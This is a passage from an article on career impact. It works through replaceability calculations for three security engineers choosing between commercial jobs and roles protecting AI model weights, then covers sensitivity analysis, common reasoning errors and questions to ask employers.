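The first engineer has secured cloud systems for 12 years. She has offers from a software company and an AI developer's weight-security team. To isolate replaceability, we set w = 1 and d = 0 for both jobs.

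| Job | a | q | q′ | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 | 0.335 |
| Weight security | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.86 |

Lower replaceability alone makes the weight-security job about 2.6 times as valuable. That is probably a little high, because 0.8 is the top of the ten-year range for such specialists, while 0.3 is in the lower half of the range for senior commercial engineers. The midpoints of the two ranges give a ratio of about 2.0. In the first year or two, when the software company would also struggle to replace her, the ratio is only about 1.3.

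Before multiplying by w, the weight-security job can score at most 1, when q = 1 and d = 0. That is about three times the commercial job's 0.335, so any larger difference between the two jobs must come from w. With w = 50, the weight-security job scores 43, or 128 times as much as the commercial job, and nearly all of that ratio comes from the guess of 50.

The ranking flips if w is below 0.39, which means she would have to believe that a year of weight security reduces catastrophic risk by less than 39% as much as a year at an ordinary software company. An effect that small seems unlikely for the work in general, but it could be true of a particular job, for instance if the developer never installs what she designs.

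Suppose she has only the commercial offer and a chance h of getting the other job. Suppose also that if she turned down the offer and then didn't get the other job, she would do nothing useful for a year. Waiting would then be better when h × w × 0.86 is more than 0.335. At a 10% chance, w would have to be at least 3.9, and at 2% it would have to be about 19. With w = 50, even a 1% chance would justify waiting, though this ignores her living expenses. She can usually avoid the risk by taking the commercial job and continuing to apply.

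### A mid-career AppSec engineer

The second engineer has six years' experience, all at banks. She is considering a job at another bank, an AppSec job at an AI developer, and a job designing isolated networks for model weights, though she lacks the hardware background for the last one.

| Job | w | a | q | q′ | Net value (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| AppSec at an AI developer | 10.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
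| Isolated networks | 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.0 |

The score of 10.8 is based on the assumption that a fifth of the AI developer's AppSec work helps protect weights, valued at 50, and that the rest is ordinary commercial work, valued at 1. She is easier to replace there than at the bank because the salary attracts many good applicants, but the job still scores more than six times as much. The two jobs would be equal if she spent only 1.3% of her time protecting weights, or about half an hour a week. If weight security were worth 5 instead of 50, she would have to spend more than six hours a week on it for the jobs to be equal, so what she would actually work on matters a lot.

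She may be able to influence that. A civil servant commenting on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* thought the most valuable job would be one you create for yourself by spotting work that needs doing in a policy area you know well. If she spent a tenth of her time on a safeguard that nobody else would have proposed, that work alone would score 0.1 × 50 = 5, more than the whole job did before.

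The isolated-networks post has the highest w and the worst result. If the employer picks her by mistake, or because it overvalues her commitment, she displaces someone who would have done the job better, and the high w multiplies the loss. Interviews make such mistakes fairly likely.

Where the displaced person goes can reverse this result. If that person moves to AI policy work worth five commercial years, d adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the total becomes +2. But *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an EA Forum post, warns that someone who takes a job another person could have done about as well may mostly advance the other person's priorities, which may be quite different from her own. If the displaced person cares mainly about global health, the engineer should count d as close to zero when estimating her effect on catastrophic risk, even if the displaced person does a great deal of good.

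Replaceability doesn't affect the estimate if the two candidates are equally good and the displaced one finds work outside the field that is just as valuable as the post. In that case q′ = q and d = w × q, so the formula gives w × q whatever the value of a. Todd made the same point to Koehler, saying that she adds her own work if nobody else would do the job, and otherwise frees the other person for other work. This requires enough good jobs for both of them, which is a lot to assume in a field this small.

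This engineer could also take a commercial job to improve her later options. By the earlier estimate, a year in a weight-security post is worth 22.5 commercial years after allowing for replacement, so each percentage point added to her chance of getting such a year is worth about 0.23 commercial years. A cloud provider job that otherwise scored the same as the bank job would match the AI developer's AppSec post if it raised her chance by about 11 percentage points more than the AppSec post would. That might be realistic if she worked on permissions and isolation against capable attackers, but not if she mostly reviewed web forms.

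### A junior penetration tester

The third engineer has just finished a degree and can run the standard tools. A consultancy offers her one of eight trainee places. Since qualified applicants are plentiful, a = 0.1. After subtracting her supervisor's time, q = 0.4, compared with 0.38 for the next applicant. The net value is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.38, or about 0.06.

The two outputs are close because the consultancy hires several people at once. In 80,000 Hours' simulation of hiring rounds, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, even when ability had a long upper tail.

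A junior post in weight security looks better under the earlier guess that a motivated beginner delivers 30% of an experienced engineer's output and takes up 10% of a senior colleague's time, which makes q 0.2. If the next applicant is a similar beginner with a q′ of 0.19, the result is 50 × (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.19), or about 1.5. But if she needs 30% of the colleague's time, her net contribution in the first year is zero. And if the next candidate is an experienced engineer with a q′ of 0.8, hiring her instead loses the equivalent of 26 commercial years. Few employers would knowingly make that choice, but one that puts commitment ahead of experience might.

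She is also unlikely to get such a post. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven roles stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. The sample is small and covers all kinds of work, so there may well have been no junior security posts that day. Anthropic's job board, which the project counted separately, had a nearly identical share of early-career roles.

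For her, then, almost all the value of a commercial job comes from what it leads to. Raising her chance of later doing a year of weight security by one percentage point is worth about four times the direct value of the trainee place. If routine web testing adds one point and a junior detection job at a cloud provider adds three, the totals are about 0.3 and 0.7, although she is equally replaceable in both. The detection job would be the better choice even if it took her six months longer to get.

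Those points may be worth less by the time she can use them. MATS reports that the organizations it interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most of those organizations hire researchers, but AI tools seem to be having a similar effect on routine security testing. She should therefore give little weight to a route that leads only to other junior jobs.

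### Which input matters most

The table below starts from the senior engineer's weight-security job, with w = 50 and a net value of 43, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Net value | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 to 5 | 43 to 44 | 1.02 |
| q′ | 0.95 to 0.5 | 40.5 to 45 | 1.1 |
| a | 0.5 to 1 | 32.5 to 50 | 1.5 |
| q | 0.6 to 1.2 | 23 to 53 | 2.3 |
| w | 5 to 200 | 4.3 to 172 | 40 |

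w matters most by a wide margin. That is partly because it has the widest range, but the range is wide for a reason. The added-job share can't go above 1, and there is at least indirect evidence about it, whereas w has no ceiling and nobody has measured it. Uncertainty about the size of the field is enough to change w by a factor of five, if each doubling of the staff brings equal progress and the true number is anywhere from 40 to 200 full-time equivalents.

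In the commercial job, a matters more. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.65 increases the net value from about 0.15 to 0.67. But even 0.67 is far below 4.3, the lowest figure for weight security in the table, so the ranking doesn't change. Here a matters mainly for someone choosing between two commercial jobs with about the same w.

Todd reached a similar conclusion about careers in general. He guessed that supply and demand reduce a person's impact by about half on average, and told Koehler that the other uncertainties in a career choice tend to be much bigger. Koehler and colleagues report that 80,000 Hours therefore gives replaceability little prominence when it helps people compare jobs, and puts more emphasis on the organization's impact, how well the person fits the job and what the job prepares them for.

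AI could raise or lower w. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that the value of training more people for AI security depends on how models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos change cybersecurity work, and calls for a good forecast. If AI soon does most of the defensive engineering, an extra engineer may add little. If it makes attacks much cheaper before defenders catch up, the next two years of her work could be worth more than the following ten.

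An engineer with a week to improve her estimate should therefore spend most of it on w. She will probably learn more from finding out whether the developer has budgeted for the safeguard she would build, and whether researchers have agreed to work with it, than from another salary survey.

### Common errors

Many people treat replaceability as all or nothing, which in the first case means rounding 0.335 to zero or one. The mistake is more serious when a job does harm. Kuhn complained that people excuse work in an unethical industry by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells hacking tools to repressive governments, and her work has a w of −20. With the other inputs from the first commercial job, she causes 6.7 commercial years' worth of harm, while the excuse implies she causes none. 80,000 Hours adds that most moral theories that don't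 judge acts purely by their results forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway.

Another mistake is to count the employer's loss as a loss to safety. A bank may lose $1 million a year if it leaves its AppSec post empty. That gives the bank a reason to raise the salary and suggests that the next candidate is hard to find, but it is almost no evidence about w. This mistake is easiest to make at an AI developer, where an engineer can take either a delayed product launch or a weaker defense against spies as a sign that the company needs them.

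National shortage figures are misleading when people apply them to one role. The consultancy has a queue of applicants, so the junior tester would be wrong to infer from CyberSeek's ratio of 74 workers per 100 jobs that her trainee place had a 26% chance of staying empty without her. Using a = 0.26 instead of 0.1 would double her estimated net value to 0.12.

People also forget that they may not get the job. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, had the impression that every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board attracts hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and concluded that the jobs don't look neglected even if the problems are. Todd put the acceptance rate for a typical job at 1 to 10%, and suggested that a severe shortage of skills might raise it from 2% to 6%. If the results of applications were independent, that increase would raise the chance of getting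 at least one offer in ten applications from 18% to 46%. They usually aren't independent, because the same gap in someone's experience can lead to ten rejections.

The hiring rate for commercial engineering jobs looks even worse, at 0.2% of applications, according to the *Talent Intelligence Report* (2026) from Gem, which sells recruiting software. That average includes many people who apply regardless of fit, so it understates a suitable candidate's chances. Candidates whom recruiters approach first are eight times as likely to be hired as those who apply unprompted, so it is worth asking someone in the field for an introduction before sending more cold applications.

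Low odds shouldn't stop her from applying, because the job could last for years. But she needs a real fallback, and Todd warns that another highly competitive job doesn't count as one.

### Questions for employers

The best time to ask is after she has a written offer, when a frank question is unlikely to lose her the job. Gem reports that candidates accept 82% of offers, so most employers have recently had an offer declined and should be able to say what they did next.

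- If I declined, would you make an offer to someone else, search again or leave the post empty? What happened the last time someone declined?
- Who is doing the work now? If colleagues already cover half of it, an empty post loses only the other half.
- Do you have a fixed number of posts, or would you hire two people if both were good enough? When did you last do that?
- How much money would make you equally happy to hire your second choice? How much would make you equally happy to hire nobody?
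- What did the last person in this job do in a typical week? What did they want to do that the company wouldn't approve?
- Who would supervise me, and how many other people do they supervise?
- What happened to the other finalists from your last hiring round?

The two questions about money are adapted from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*. Dividing the first answer by the second gives a rough estimate of g, the share of her work that the next candidate wouldn't match. If a manager answers $60,000 and $300,000, then g is 0.2 and q′ is 0.8. Individual answers are unreliable because answers in the survey typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a manager trying to recruit her has a reason to exaggerate both figures.

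The survey also gives some reason to believe an employer that says it would rather hire nobody than its second choice. For junior posts, respondents valued having their second choice at a median of $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring someone. But if an employer says this about a trainee place, she should ask how many people applied.
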